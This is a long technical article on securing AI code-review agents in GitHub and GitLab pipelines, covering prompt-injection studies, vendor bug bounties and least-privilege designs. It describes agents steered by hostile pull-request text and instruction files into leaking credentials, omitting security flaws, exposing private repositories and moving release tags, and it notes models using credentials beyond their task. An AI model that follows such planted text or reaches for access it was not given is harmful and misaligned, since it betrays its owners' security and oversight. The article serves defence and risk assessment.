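Neither trigger suits an AI reviewer well. The reviewer normally calls its model with a key that the company stores as a pipeline secret. Under `pull_request`, a job for a stranger's fork doesn't receive the key, so the reviewer can't call the model. An owner who wants automatic reviews of outside contributions therefore has a reason to switch to `pull_request_target`. Google documents this option for its Gemini component, with a security warning.

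GitHub tells owners who use that trigger to make sure the job only inspects a stranger's code as data and never executes it. An AI reviewer can follow this rule and still be unsafe. It sends the changed files to the model without running them, but if a comment in one of the files steers the model, the model may issue a command. The agent's program, which the company chose and installed, then runs that command with the company's credentials, even though the stranger supplied only text.

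An attack can work even if the model has no tools of its own. Some workflows pass a model's answer to an ordinary script, which might add a label or post a comment. If the script uses the answer without checking it, an outsider who can influence the answer can influence what the script does.

The old rule against running outside code with trusted credentials is still worth following, because hostile code can do anything the runner permits, while hostile text works only if the model follows it, and only through the model's tools. A review bot that can only read files and post a comment may leak what it reads, but it can't install a program or publish a release. Someone who checks only whether a workflow runs outside code will miss the risk of a leak.

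### Why an instruction file is worse than a description

Under `pull_request`, the checkout step copies any agent instruction file the pull request's author has added, such as CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md, and the agent's program loads it before the review begins. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Anthropic's component instructs the model to always read and follow CLAUDE.md. The model receives the pull request's description, by contrast, as part of the material to review.

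Vendors can train a model to refuse instructions in a pull request description, and newer models do this fairly well. But training a model to distrust an instruction file would defeat the file's purpose, because the team's genuine conventions also reach the model through that file.

In one test, the team tried to make Google's agent reveal its model key. The instruction failed in every run with all three Gemini models when they put it in the description, but succeeded in every run when they delivered it through GEMINI.md.

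Automatic reviews usually start as soon as a pull request opens, so the agent may have followed an unexpected instruction file before anyone reading the pull request has a chance to notice it.

By default, `pull_request_target` avoids this problem because the checkout step copies the owner's instruction files. GitHub's change in June also blocks the usual way of replacing them with a fork's versions. Neither measure helps when an author adds an instruction file on a branch in the same repository and the reviewer runs under `pull_request`.

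Blocking a few known filenames won't be enough for long. Google's agent can also load custom commands from the repository, and Anthropic's component supports custom tools written in ordinary programming languages. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as attack routes, but they expect vendors to keep adding similar features.

### How many public workflows are exposed

Wang, Hou and colleagues searched 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories for ones that pass outsiders' text to a model without an effective check on who sent it (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, May 2026). They built a program that traces text from an issue, pull request or comment into a model's prompt, and from there to the agent's tools or a later script.

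The program reported 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or about 3.7% of the total. Of these, 343 were previously unknown, and the other 153 had already been reported but not fixed. The count includes any workflow that could be attacked, whether or not an attack had succeeded.

Most of these workflows process issues rather than review code. The text came from an issue's title or body in 429 of the 496, and from a pull request's title or description in only 50. A typical workflow sorts or summarises new issues. OpenAI's Codex repository had one that anyone could trigger, which used the model to choose labels for each issue. A second job then applied whatever labels the model returned. OpenAI acknowledged the report. An attacker who exploited this flaw might only mislabel some issues, but 307 of the exploitable workflows could run commands or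 other tools.

The 3.7% figure may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from AI reviewers. It includes many workflows that do other jobs, and it leaves out attacks through instruction files, because the program did not trace text that an agent loads from the repository on its own.

The study is more useful on who can start an agent. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made components and found that only 21 offered an explicit check on the caller's identity. That comparison is slightly unfair because 301 of the components did not use a language model, but the share is below 3% even without them.

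The exploitable workflows were concentrated in components without such checks:

| Component | Caller check available | Workflows in the study | Exploitable workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's Gemini CLI | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| OpenAI's Codex | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Caller checks are probably only part of the explanation, since a workflow that summarises bug reports has to respond to strangers, while a code reviewer can often ignore them. But the researchers also found 362 workflows in which a check blocked an otherwise exploitable path. The component supplied an effective check in 335 of them, and the workflow's author had added one in only 56 (some had both). Most people evidently rely on the component's defaults, so if a vendor leaves access control to its customers,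 many of them will probably have none.

Fixes were slow. The team prioritised 187 of the previously unknown cases, but 102 of those repositories had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability. By publication, the team had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. One of Google's official example workflows was also vulnerable, and Google has since fixed it.

### GitInject's attacks on live workflows

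Isbarov and colleagues tested what happens when someone uses one of the openings whose frequency Wang and colleagues measured. Their tool, GitInject, creates a temporary public repository, installs a real workflow and opens a pull request or issue that contains hostile text. After the job finishes, GitInject checks the result through GitHub's API and deletes the repository. An attack counts as successful if, for example, a token has appeared in a comment. For attacks meant to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, a second model judged the review, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

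They ran eleven attack scenarios against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Some scenarios applied to several workflows, which gave 23 combinations. They ran each one five times per model.

| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Succeeded with at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make the reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
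| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

At least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity worked against every provider's agent.

In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness, along with an instruction file that narrowed what the reviewer should report. Anthropic's agent left the weakness out of its review, but found it when the file wasn't there. This attack doesn't need a credential or a command, so the job's log may look like that of an ordinary review.

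The attack on private repositories used Cline's sample workflow, which responded to anyone who mentioned the agent in a comment. Text in an issue led the agent to list the owner's private repositories in its reply, visible to anyone who could read the issue. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model, but the workflow had given a stranger access to an agent with the owner's authority.

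The billing attacks worked every time but did little damage. One oversized pull request cost the owner $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 followed the instructions in the text, and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred of them would cost an estimated $32 to $111.

### How far the results carry

Excluding billing attacks, six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every instruction that arrived in a description or issue. GPT-4o-mini followed both it received, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash each followed one of four. Attacks through instruction files succeeded far more often, even against the most capable Gemini model in the study, so a company can't assume that upgrading the model will solve the problem.

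The five runs of each test on GitHub always agreed, but five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The researchers' 95% intervals for the success rate range from 0% to 43% after five failures and from 57% to 100% after five successes. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all five runs 59% of the time, but someone able to try it fifty times would almost certainly succeed, if each attempt were independent.

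The researchers also reworded two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways each. Every version worked when placed in the instruction file, and none worked when placed in the description. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one particular wording, although the researchers ran each version only once.

The researchers repeated the two attacks, one on the token and one on the reviewer's judgment, on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and can propose changes through pull requests. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when placed in the instruction file. When placed in the description, both failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the token attack worked from the description in all five runs, and the judgment attack worked once. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent trusts a description as much as an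 instruction file, but they did not test this. They wrote both workflows themselves, so the results don't cover GitLab's own AI products.

Of 69 attack variants run on GitHub, fourteen worked. Among three existing simulators, one failed to predict ten of those fourteen and the other two missed them all, partly because a simulated runner has no token left on its disk.

The Claude and Codex review workflows ran under `pull_request`, where a job for a fork would normally lack the model key. Those results are therefore better evidence about pull requests from a branch in the same repository than about those from outsiders' forks. For Google's agent, the researchers switched to `pull_request_target` so that the job would have its key.

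GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve a run before an outsider's pull request starts any job. Refusing approval stops all the attacks, but if the maintainer approves the run, the agent reads the same text with the same credentials. Isbarov and colleagues treat manual approval as a different kind of service, since the review is no longer fully automatic, and they leave it out of their tests of defences. None of the defences they tested stopped every attack without also losing some useful reviews.

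### How vendors responded to reported attacks

In December 2025, before either study, the security company Aikido Security reported that text in issues, pull requests and commits could steer agents in these workflows on GitHub and GitLab. According to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*, Aikido's tests showed that the problem affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Google fixed its Gemini repository within four days.

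In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, published a set of attacks called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the results and the vendors' responses:

| Tool | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The agent ran commands and revealed credentials in its findings or the job's log | Rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked one command |
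| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The agent revealed a full API key | Paid $1,337 and added protective wording to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | The agent got past protections for secrets and the network firewall | Paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation |

The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's tools started automatically. The attack on Copilot required someone at the target to assign the attacker's issue to the agent. That makes the attack harder, but assigning issues to the agent is a normal part of using the product.

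Guan objected that Google's agent kept the same tools and that Anthropic had removed one command instead of allowing only those a security review needs. Guan did not try to defeat Anthropic's fix completely, so it is uncertain whether a revised attack would have worked. But the criticism is sound, because if an agent can still run commands in an environment that holds a credential, its safety depends on each decision its model makes. GitHub openly acknowledged this in its response.

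The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that the three companies, including GitHub's owner Microsoft, paid the researchers and then kept quiet about the flaws. As a result, customers who had pinned their workflows to a specific older version may not have known that they needed to update.

Guan's attack on the Anthropic tool began with a pull request's title. In GitInject's tests on GitHub, Claude models resisted every attempt to steal a token through a description or issue. The results don't conflict, because the two teams tested different Anthropic products with different text, but they show why a failed attack in one study is weak evidence that a whole category of attack no longer works.

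Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks, and they warn that some may no longer work. Criminals have also used this approach. In February 2026, an attack on Cline that began with a GitHub issue led to an unauthorised release of its software.

### Who could exploit this in a private repository

Misleading a review bot helps an attacker only if the bot has access that the attacker lacks. An employee who can push to a private repository can usually edit a workflow file on a new branch and obtain the secrets passed to that workflow's jobs. That employee gains little by misleading the bot, unless the bot can access other repositories or the company protects its most valuable secrets separately.

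People who cannot push code have more to gain than those who can. They include a contractor with read-only access, or a customer whose bug report an employee pastes into a pull request. Neither could run a command on the company's runner directly, but an AI reviewer may read what they wrote while it is able to run commands there.

GitHub's fork restrictions don't help in these cases because there is no fork, and the employee who opened the pull request passes any caller check.

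GitInject tested an attack on a workflow in which Claude reads the pipeline's log and repairs failed builds. In all five runs, text in the log led Claude to move a release tag to unreviewed code. GitInject excluded the attack from its results as out of reach for an outsider, because GitHub never started the repair job when the attack came from a fork.

In a private repository, the likely attacker may be someone using a stolen employee account that can push to branches. If the company lets only its release managers and its pipeline move release tags, the attacker can't move one directly. But the attacker can still push a failing test whose output the repair agent will read, and the agent may be allowed to move the tag.

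## Limiting the reviewer by separating reading from writing

Neither a better model nor a warning in its instructions reliably stops hostile text from steering an AI reviewer. A company therefore has to limit what the reviewer can do if it follows such text. Least privilege means giving an identity only the access its task requires, for only as long as it requires it. For an AI reviewer, this involves more than the permissions on GitHub's installation screen:

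| Dimension | What the company decides | A narrow choice for a reviewer that only comments |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Which code a single review can read | The repository that contains the pull request |
| Permissions | What the reviewer can read and change there | Read contents, write to pull requests |
| Duration | How long its credential works | Until the review ends |
| Tools | Which actions the model can request | Read files and propose comments, but run no commands |
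| Network destinations | Where the agent's machine can send data | The source host and the model service |

A permissive setting in one row can undo strict settings in the others. A reviewer whose token covers only one repository and expires after ten minutes can still leak that repository's code if it can open any web address.

These limits are reliable only if something other than the model enforces them. Many of the vulnerable workflows that Wang and colleagues found relied on a sentence telling the agent to ignore prompt injection. An attacker can try to get the model to disregard that sentence, but even if this works, GitHub will reject a write made with a read-only token.

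Even a narrow reviewer has to read text that outsiders may have written and then write to the pull request. If one process does both, anyone who steers it can use its write access. A company can avoid this by splitting the work between two jobs, one that reads the text but can't write, and one that can write but accepts only a few kinds of request.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the work

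GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, separates reading from writing in this way. The user describes the task in plain language in a Markdown file, with settings at the top that list the trigger, the permissions and the kinds of write the agent may propose. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. A company can write a code-review workflow with the tool, though teams also use it for other tasks, such as sorting issues or updating documentation.

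In GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers explain that they assume an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the order of the jobs. For the pull request that changes how a product handles logins, it would work like this:

1. **Compiling the workflow.** Before any review runs, the compiler checks the settings. In strict mode, it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of permitted websites. It also pins third-party components to exact versions.
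2. **Checking the request.** When the pull request opens, one job checks the role of the person who triggered the workflow. Another cleans the text, for instance by removing links to unapproved sites and disabling HTML tags, including the comments that GitHub normally hides from readers.
3. **Running the agent.** The agent works in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall limits which sites it can reach. The model key and the credentials for outside tools stay in separate containers, which make authenticated requests on the agent's behalf.
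4. **Recording proposed writes.** To comment on the login code, the agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request and saves it to a file. Nothing appears on the pull request yet.
5. **Scanning the proposals.** After the agent finishes, a separate job without write access has a model look for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. If the scan finds a threat or fails to run, the workflow normally stops.
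6. **Applying them.** Another job checks the number of requests, cleans their text and confirms that they concern a permitted repository. Only then does it send them to GitHub, using just the permissions that those kinds of write need.

Suppose an attacker writes text in a pull request that gets the agent to try to move a release tag and post fifty comments, when the workflow allows only ten. The agent can't move the tag because it has read-only access and no tool for doing so. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the write job rejects the whole batch of comments because it exceeds the limit. The attacker has blocked the review but hasn't changed any code.

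Qodo Merge lacked a check like this when GitLab ran parts of its comments as commands. Agentic Workflows treats the model's answer as untrusted input, even though the company chose the model and wrote its instructions.

The tool went through a technical preview in February 2026 and a public preview that GitHub (2026) announced in June. It became generally available for every repository on github.com on 28 October, as Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. However, GitHub still offers stronger isolation, with a small virtual machine for the agent, only as a preview, and the October specification for writes is a working draft.

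### What the design leaves open

An agent that overlooks a flaw can pass all of these checks. If hostile text causes it to ignore a weakness in the login code, it proposes a polite comment of normal length with no secrets, and the write job posts it. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

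The scanning model is unlikely to detect the omission. It receives the agent's proposed writes, any code the agent wrote and the workflow's instructions, but not the live repository. Without the login code, it has little chance of identifying what the review left out.

The scan can also miss the threats it does look for. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it uses the same AI engine as the main agent by default, so the two may miss the same threats. It reads output that an attacker may have influenced. A company can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog for secrets and Semgrep for dangerous code. Authors can also turn the scan off, and some may be tempted to, because a reviewer that quotes a password from the code in a comment could trigger the check for leaked secrets.

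Separating the jobs doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can read too much. In July 2026, during the public preview, Noma Security disclosed an attack it called GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that a stranger could obtain private data by posting one issue in a public repository. The agent read a private repository of the same organisation and published what it found.

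SiliconANGLE called this a critical vulnerability in the feature, while Expert Insights blamed a misconfigured workflow (*Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, 2026). Both descriptions are partly right. A job token covers only the repository that contains the workflow, so somebody had presumably given this agent a broader credential. But the attack also shows that a permitted write can carry private data out, even when the agent can't write directly. GitHub's October specification by default blocks the movement of private data to public places, and strict mode rejects workflows that turn this block off.

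The agent can also use the model key without seeing it. A separate container holds the key and forwards requests from the agent's container, but GitHub warns that this separate container can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of other code running alongside the agent. An attacker therefore can't copy the key but might still run up the bill. The default limits are $10 for each run and $50 a day for each workflow, after which the agent doesn't run. An attacker who used up the day's budget could stop later pull requests from getting a review.

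For private repositories, a company also has to turn on one protection itself, the Agentic Workflows filter that hides content from the agent according to who wrote it and whether anyone has merged it. On public repositories, GitHub automatically limits the agent to content from owners, members and collaborators. Even with the same limit on a private repository, the filter identifies the author by the account that posted the text, so anything an employee pastes in counts as the employee's.

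The protections apply only to the standard jobs, not to direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A team that adds its own job to post results faster may bring back the risk that the design removed.

Few workflow authors write instructions that make up for such gaps. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of real workflows, found instructions about prompt injection in 9.4% of cases and restrictions on the agent's environment in 13.9%. These low numbers matter less here than elsewhere, because the compiled settings apply whether or not the instructions mention them.

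### How well GitInject's defences worked

Companies that run an agent directly in a pipeline job can add some of these limits one at a time. Isbarov and colleagues tested each one against nine of their attacks, all delivered through a pull request. To see what each defence broke, they also gave the reviewer five ordinary tasks, including reviewing vulnerable code, finding a gap in the tests and noticing outdated documentation. They ran every scenario five times with each defence.

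| Defence | Tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Don't save the checkout credential | 5 | 6 | Four attacks that hid a flaw, theft of the Gemini model key, billing |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four attacks that hid a flaw, billing |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Token theft and a hidden flaw, both through the description, and billing |
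| Review only trusted authors | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this test |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | Everything |
| Credential, tool and Markdown defences together | 4 | 2 | A hidden flaw through the description, billing |
| The same three, plus trusted authors only | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this test |

Nine attacks and five tasks are too few to give general success rates. The table is more useful for seeing why each defence worked or failed.

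The checkout step saves the job token for later Git commands, but a reviewer that already has the code and posts comments through GitHub's API doesn't need it. One line in the workflow file stops the checkout step from saving the token, and adding it stopped three attacks without affecting any of the five tasks. The researchers recommend this setting for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an AI agent. A job that commits fixes does need a credential to push, which is another reason to put writes in a separate job. The setting doesn't remove other keys, such as the model key that Google's agent keeps elsewhere on the runner.

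**The agent's tools.** Removing shell commands stopped every attempt to steal a credential, including the model key, because each attempt depended on running a command. It had no effect on the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment, which tried to make it leave a flaw out of its review. The reviewer can do that without running a command, and the company can't remove its ability to write reviews because that is its job.

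Restricting the tools caused one task to fail, which needed a shell command. Removing Markdown files also caused one failure, as did applying all three defences together, so the same task probably failed each time.

Removing the Markdown files stopped six attacks by deleting the hostile instruction files before the agent could load them. It also hides real documentation from the reviewer and misses instructions in other formats. Isbarov and colleagues say the general solution is to keep all agent configuration files out of untrusted branches, but the vendor decides which files those are.

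**The author filter.** Reviewing only trusted authors scores better than all four defences together, since it stops every attack and loses one task instead of two. It stops the attacks because all nine came from people outside the trusted list, who were denied a review. The reviewer itself is no harder to fool, and honest outside contributors are denied reviews too.

In a private repository, nearly every author is already on the list, so the filter would do little against a stolen employee account or hostile text that an employee pastes in by mistake. It wouldn't help against an instruction file that someone had merged earlier. The other three defences combined are a better guide for private code, because they work regardless of who opened the pull request.

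Preventing the agent from merging stopped none of the attacks, because none needed a merge. The restriction is still sensible, because it gives a person a chance to catch what the agent missed. But it doesn't make the agent's review more accurate or prevent it from leaking a credential in a comment.

Only the author filter stopped the billing attack, because any automatic review has to call the model. A workflow can reject very large pull requests before calling the model, though this also blocks some legitimate ones, or it can cap spending, as Agentic Workflows does.

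### Approving each run by hand

All of these defences let a review start without anyone's permission. A company can instead require an employee to approve each run. This option isn't in the table because the review is then no longer automatic.

If a company opens 200 pull requests a week and each takes two minutes to check, approvals take almost seven hours a week. The delay may be worse, because AI reviews usually arrive within minutes, but a developer who opens a pull request late in the afternoon might wait until the next morning for somebody to start one.

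Approving a run is also awkward, because the approver has to look for text that might steer a model, perhaps inside a long file, before any review has pointed out what deserves attention. Employees who read that carefully have already done much of the review, and the rest will soon approve runs out of habit. Requiring approval makes sense for an open-source project that gets a few pull requests a month from strangers, but in a private repository it would mostly slow down colleagues.

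GitHub's built-in approval setting covers outside contributors, so a company would need another method for branches inside a private repository. The simplest is to start a review only when an employee asks for one.

Asking for approval after the agent has finished is often better. Rojas notes that Agentic Workflows can be set to require an employee's approval before any write job runs. The employee then judges the proposed fix, which is much easier than predicting how a model might react to a piece of text. This works well for code changes but adds little for comments, because an employee can't tell from a comment which flaw the agent left out.

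### A worked configuration

Suppose a company has 40 private repositories on GitHub, two of which deploy to production. It wants AI comments on every change and automatic fixes in a few repositories. It already pays for Copilot, and its developers work on branches, not forks.

A single vendor app with write access to all 40 repositories would do the job, but anyone who stole the vendor's key could then change the production code. The company can instead write two agentic workflows, one that comments and one that proposes fixes:

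| | Comment workflow | Fix workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All 40 | Five |
| Trigger | A pull request opens or gets new commits | Every night, on the main branch |
| Agent's access to GitHub | Read contents and pull requests | Read contents |
| Write job's permissions | Pull requests | Contents and pull requests |
| Most it can write in one run | Ten comments | One pull request |
| Agent's tools | Read files and pull requests | Read and edit its own copy of the code, run tests |
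| Network destinations | GitHub and the model service | The same, plus the package registry the tests need |

The company installs no vendor app and adds the fix workflow to only five repositories, excluding both production repositories. It should also leave out any library that the production services use, because a bad fix there could reach production with the next update. Repositories whose pipelines give valuable secrets to every branch are also a poor choice, since the pipeline may test a proposed fix before anyone has read it. Both workflows run on GitHub's temporary machines, separate from any machine the company uses for deployment.

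Each agent's job token covers its own repository and expires when the job ends. Both workflows also need the `copilot-requests: write` permission, which lets the job use the company's Copilot plan but doesn't allow changes to the repository. According to GitHub, this means there is no separate model credential to set up. The company should read the compiled workflows before merging them, because the standard job for general comments may also request write access to issues.

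In the five repositories that get fixes, the main branch requires an employee's approval, so the write job can open a pull request there but can't get it merged on its own. AI approvals don't count in any of the 40 repositories.

The comment workflow uses the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. Because the developers work on branches, its job gets the access it needs without the riskier `pull_request_target`. However, developers can edit the workflow on their own branches, so the company adds a push ruleset that stops everyone except a small platform team from changing workflow files on any branch.

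The rule has to cover the plain-language instructions as well as the compiled file. GitHub loads the instructions at each run, so edits to them take effect without recompiling the workflow. Changes to the permissions, trigger and network rules take effect only after someone recompiles it.

The fix workflow runs at night so that it reads only code that has already passed review. The company also sets its content filter to show only merged material, so text in an open pull request or a customer's bug report never reaches the agent that can propose code changes.

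In both workflows, the runner copies only the main branch, and the comment agent fetches the proposed changes through its read-only GitHub tools. If a pull request adds a CLAUDE.md file, the model receives it as part of the change under review, and the agent's program doesn't load it as guidance. This works for instruction files with any name, including names that vendors introduce later, and the reviewer can still read the documentation. The platform team must approve changes to instruction files on the main branch.

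Wang and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for prompts that handle issues, and it also applies to pull requests. The workflow should pass the agent only the pull request's number and let the agent fetch the title and description with a limited command. This keeps outside text out of the company's own instructions.

GitInject did not test this exact arrangement. The model still reads the hostile text and might follow it, as some models followed text in a description. The company should check that no later step in the compiled workflow switches to the pull request's branch, because that would bring the problem back.

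The comment agent can reach only GitHub and the model service over the network, since it doesn't need a web browser or package downloads. The fix agent can also reach one package registry, because it has to install the project's dependencies to run the tests. The company lists each allowed address in full.

Agentic Workflows uses the same list to choose which links to keep when it cleans text, so allowing a site for downloads also allows links to it. The company should leave out any site where an outsider could collect data from request URLs.

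The default spending limit is $50 a day for each workflow, so an attack on 45 workflows at once could cost up to $2,250 a day. A limit of $10 could be enough for a quiet repository.

If hostile text fools the comment agent, the attacker can make it read one repository and post up to ten comments there. Anyone who sees those comments can already read that repository, so a leak through them reveals little. The attacker can't reach the other 39 repositories or change any code. The most likely harm is that the agent overlooks a flaw, which could be serious in the two production repositories. The company should have someone who knows the code approve every change to those two, as it would without the AI reviewer.

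The company gives up several things for this:

- **Large fixes before merging.** The reviewer can suggest replacement lines for a small mistake, but the developer has to make bigger corrections. In the five repositories with automatic fixes, those arrive the night after the merge. The other 35 get none.
- **A view across repositories.** The reviewer can't check how a change in one service affects another.
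- **Running the proposed code.** The comment agent can't test its suspicions by executing the change. The ordinary pipeline still runs the tests.
- **Quick changes to the instructions.** Developers can't try out new guidance for the reviewer on a branch, and have to wait for the platform team to approve it.
- **Convenience.** Somebody has to maintain 45 workflows instead of installing one app, although GitHub lets companies manage them centrally.

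A company without a platform team may find the last of these too expensive. It could instead have a hosted reviewer with read-only code access write the comments, and keep the fix workflow in the five repositories. That would avoid most of the maintenance, but someone who stole the vendor's app key could then read the code in all 40 repositories.

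## Managing the reviewer as a privileged identity

A company can carefully limit an AI reviewer's access at installation and still lose control of it later. The vendor may ask for more permissions, the employee who set it up may leave, or the company may stop using the product without revoking its access. Security teams already have routines for preventing such lapses with their most sensitive accounts, called privileged identities.

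A privileged identity is an account or credential whose misuse could change production software or expose confidential data. A review bot can therefore be privileged even if it has never caused trouble.

Few review bots can change settings and grant access to others, as a human administrator usually can. But a bot runs unattended, with a credential that works for anyone who has a copy. An administrator normally signs in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and a colleague can ask them about a strange action.

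The AI reviewer also differs from an ordinary service account (one used by a program) because the reviewer's requests depend partly on the text it reads. A backup program, by contrast, copies the same folders every night, so its owner knows what its account should be doing.

The program around the model holds the credentials, so the model is not the identity either. If the vendor switches models, the reviewer's access stays the same. Revoking the model key stops the reviews but not the tool's access to the code.

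### Does every reviewer qualify?

The argument for managing an AI reviewer as a privileged identity has four premises:

- An identity is privileged if its misuse could change production software or expose confidential data.
- The reviewer's credential can read private code, and sometimes change it.
- That code is confidential, or a change to it could reach production.
- Misuse is likely enough to justify the extra work.

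The definition also covers most developers who can push to a product's code, but this breadth is manageable because a company can match the effort to the blast radius instead of applying the same heavy procedure to every privileged identity. The reviewer's access is easy to establish from its permissions, while the sensitivity of the code varies much more.

Suppose a reviewer can read one private repository, which contains the text of a company's public help pages, and can comment on pull requests there. Someone who stole its credential could read text that is already on the website and post misleading comments. They couldn't change production software or learn anything confidential, so this reviewer isn't a privileged identity.

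That conclusion holds only if the repository's history contains no working keys and its pull requests include no drafts about unannounced products. If the reviewer runs in the pipeline, its runner must also hold no other secrets. Someone has to check these conditions. An administrator could also extend the app to every repository later, so the company should still keep a record of the reviewer and reconsider its status whenever its access changes.

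### Stolen and forgotten credentials

*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a large-scale campaign to collect GitHub credentials, which the cloud security company Wiz has tracked since 15 September. The attacker uses a stolen token to plant a pipeline job in every repository the token can reach, and the job reveals the repository's secrets. The researchers recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts.

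Since July, GitHub has held suspicious pipeline runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. The hold stopped the planted job in every public case McCarthy and Ramati checked. It doesn't cover private repositories, where some of the attacks succeeded.

In some large organisations, the attacker used tokens belonging to several employees and automation accounts within minutes, cloning private repositories before planting the job. Hours later, someone used an affected organisation's cloud credentials to list the secrets it stored in Amazon Web Services. A review bot with a long-lived token would be exposed to the same attack, although the automation accounts in these cases weren't necessarily AI reviewers.

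A second campaign began on 10 November. Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* attributes it to a wave of compromised accounts. According to Aikido's counts, reported by Zorz (2026) in *Check your GitHub repos*, the attacker used 4,837 accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, and the malicious code ran in more than 1,800 of them. Of the test pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account could reach but didn't own. A company can therefore be attacked through a collaborator's stolen token even if none of its own employees' credentials were stolen.

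McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's credentials to earlier supply-chain attacks and to infostealers, malware that copies passwords and tokens from a computer. Infostealers also contributed to Megalodon, a campaign in May. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Hudson Rock matched 331 of that campaign's 978 usernames to infected computers. At least 57 of Megalodon's victims appeared again in Gheist, which suggests that many people don't fully clean up after a theft.

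Companies also leave credentials working after they stop using them. Pogorelec (2026), in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, reports measurements by BlueFlag Security:

| What BlueFlag measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Repository access tokens with no expiry date | 99% |
| Repository access tokens that allow code changes | 84% |
| Repository access tokens unused for more than 90 days but not revoked | 47% |
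| Accounts used by AI agents that have administrator permissions | 68% |
| Accounts used by AI agents that nobody monitors for unusual behaviour | 81% |

BlueFlag sells tools for managing this kind of access, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its figures are most relevant to a company that connected its reviewer with an employee's token and then forgot about it. A GitHub App's installation tokens always expire after an hour, so the 99% must mostly be other credentials, such as personal tokens. The figures for agents also include coding assistants that work under a developer's own account.

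### When the model exceeds its task

Even without an attacker, a model may also use a credential that nobody meant to give it, because the credential helps it finish a task.

A reviewer that only reads a change and comments on it usually has everything it needs. An agent that fixes code has more reason to look for access it wasn't given, for instance when a test fails because it needs a database password.

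In an ordinary pipeline job, the reviewer may easily find the job token, because the checkout step leaves it on the disk by default.

A vendor can also change the model behind its reviewer without asking its customers, and the new model may behave differently. Keeping unnecessary credentials off the agent's machine is safer than relying on a particular model not to use them.

### Whose authority should the bot use?

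When someone asks a bot to do something, the source host can check the bot's permissions, the person's or both. If it checks only the bot's, a contractor with access to one project may be able to use the bot to reach other projects. If the bot acts through the person's account, it can do everything that person can, and the logs may attribute the bot's work to them.

GitLab's solution, composite identity, combines the identities of a service account and the person who made the request in a single token. GitLab (2025) introduced it for an integration with Amazon's coding agent. GitLab checks both identities on every request and refuses access if either lacks permission. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the stricter of the two roles applies.

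Suppose a bot's service account has the Developer role in 40 projects:

| Who asks | That person's access | What the bot can use |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor | Developer in one of the projects | Developer access to that project |
| A team leader | Maintainer, a higher role, in 12 of them | Developer access to those 12 |
| The group's owner | Full control of all 40 | Developer access to all 40 |

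The last row is a weakness if outsiders' text can steer the bot. If the owner asks the bot to review the contractor's merge request, the bot can reach all 40 projects while it reads the contractor's text, and the contractor can read its comments. Composite identity stops people from gaining access through their own requests to the bot, but it doesn't stop an author from misleading a bot started by someone with more access. The company still needs to limit each review to one project.

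Composite identity also doesn't apply to scheduled runs, because no user requests them. The service account's role is the only limit on those runs, so a bot that proposes fixes every night should have its own account with narrow permissions.

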